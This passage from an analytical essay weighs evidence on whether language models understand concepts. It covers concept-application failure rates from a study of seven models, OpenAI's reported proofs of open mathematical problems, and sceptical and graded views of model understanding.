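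The experimenters first tested understanding by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to decide whether an example fits the concept, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits. In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample and later judged its own work.

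Mancoridis and colleagues report classification and self-judgment on a scale where 1 means guessing, so their overall classification score of 0.55 corresponds to 27.5% wrong answers. The table converts those scores into percentages. The first three columns cover only concepts the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Wrong classification | Failed to write an example | Failed to edit | Disagreed with own example |
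|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 |

Every model tested shows a large gap between defining a concept and using it. The gap can't come from following someone else's mistake, because the models weren't given one. This makes it stronger evidence than a wrong 54 carried through to the final answer that a model may have knowledge in one form but lack it in another.

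But this argument depends on a comparison with people, and no group of people took the tests. Students often recite a definition that they can't apply, so a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection. In a further analysis, they required correct answers to several classification questions as well as the definition, and performance on new questions improved only modestly. But their criterion was strict. To pass, the model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would pass in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of cases.

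They address the worry that people might fail the tasks too by giving examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. This is reasonable for a failed rhyme but less convincing for the psychology questions, where experts judged whether posts from an internet forum showed a given bias. A reader could disagree with the experts about a post and still know what the sunk cost fallacy is.

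The formal definition also counts performance errors as misunderstanding, because a single wrong judgment makes f differ from f\*. The same problem affects the automatic version of the test, in which a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them and grades the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues describe the resulting rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding because, whenever the grade contradicts the answer, one of the two must be wrong. In their example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, one on the father's side and the other on the mother's. It correctly answered that the two are third cousins, then graded that answer as incorrect. Claude may have miscounted generations once, which wouldn't mean that it lacks the concept of a cousin, so the procedure gives a lower bound on errors but not on misunderstanding.

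They also conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts, meaning that a model holds conflicting versions of the same idea. That fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were inconsistent when judging about 30% of their own examples. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception, because it was consistent 98% of the time but still failed 39% of the writing tasks. It seems to have had a stable interpretation that differed from the graders'. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

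### Proofs of open problems

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 26, 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

This rules out two of the explanations that make an unchanged answer of 28 ambiguous. The models can't have recalled the proof, because nobody had found one, although they may have recalled many of the techniques. The finished proof also can't be right for the wrong reasons, as a chain about balloons can, because Lean rejects a proof with an invalid step. It is a much stronger demonstration of using concepts in new cases than anything in the edit experiments.

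It is weaker evidence that a system can detect misuse, because the system could produce many faulty attempts and rely on Lean to reject them. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) raised this possibility about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a program can check the answers.

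Details that have come out since somewhat favor the first reading. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the set covers 372 of about 4,000 open problems given to the model, with full solutions for 63% of the 372. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they say rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. On the other hand, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10, three proofs from the whole set had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, so the model had missed some of its own errors.

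An earlier result bears more directly on Marcus's question. OpenAI says that a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the idea that Lean was involved, saying that people don't use Lean when they reason. So for that proof, at least, the model apparently had to find its own mistakes.

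Some mathematicians complain that they have learned little from AI proofs. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports this reaction to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. But these remarks are about what readers understand, and someone who knows a subject well can still explain it poorly.

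In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that a proof goes through the routine setup at length but introduces its key idea without comment, as if it were obvious. This complaint could also apply to the model. Perhaps the model can't identify the important step, an ability most mathematicians would consider part of understanding. Or it may only have learned to write this way. The four abilities in the working definition don't cover this, so an experimenter would need a further test, such as asking the model which step another proof would also need.

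The proofs also come from a frontier model, while the propagated errors come from GPT-4o-mini. The proofs therefore don't show that GPT-4o-mini understands addition, and the frontier model might not accept a false sum as GPT-4o-mini did when it answered 27. Still, the proofs refute the argument's conclusion as a claim about language models in general.

### What each position has to explain

Beckmann and Queloz describe a deflationary view, citing Emily Bender and Alexander Koller among its sources, on which language models understand nothing and only match statistical patterns in words. On this view, it is not surprising that rewriting a number in another format changes an answer. The proofs are much harder to explain, and so is some evidence from inside the models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several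 languages and in pictures. When they amplified it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. A deflationist has to explain how word statistics alone produce a single internal pattern that responds to such different inputs and affects what the model writes.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a more moderate sceptic, accepts that reasoning models work but denies that their written steps are reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine, he thinks the models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and he compares the steps to words that people mumble to jog their memory. As evidence, his group replaced correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal task. Researchers at the same university call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" because it breaks down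 on unfamiliar data, as The Decoder reports in *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*.

Propagated errors look like failures, but they are hard for this position to explain. If the content of the steps barely mattered, changing 56 to 54 would not have moved the answer from 28 to exactly 27. GPT-4o-mini used the edited number correctly. Sceptics also have to explain how retrieval leads to a proof that no one had written. Kambhampati answers that models combine familiar kinds of steps, and that code and mathematics provide clear signals about which combinations work. That may be true, but mathematicians also combine familiar steps, so he would need to say what a model does differently.

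Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it. Mitchell, who shares some of Kambhampati's doubts, replies that people need right answers for the right reasons to trust a model, including in fields where they can't verify the result. A user who can't check an answer has to rely on the model to catch an error like the 54.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding comes in three levels. Conceptual understanding means having an internal representation that unites the many forms in which something appears. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such representations into facts and keeping track of changes, such as how many buttons Mark has now. Principled understanding means having a compact rule in place of memorized cases, such as a method of addition that works for any two numbers. They argue that a single model can have all three and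 still use cruder shortcuts, so the useful question is which mechanism handles a given task.

This view fits both the proofs and the 27, but it could fit almost any result, because successes can be credited to the higher levels and failures to the shortcuts. To avoid that, its defenders have to predict which mechanism a model will use and when. Garcia's work on answer lines suggests one such prediction. If a model copies a closing answer but can also follow the reasoning, it should still do well when the answer line is removed, as Qwen 2.5-3B did.
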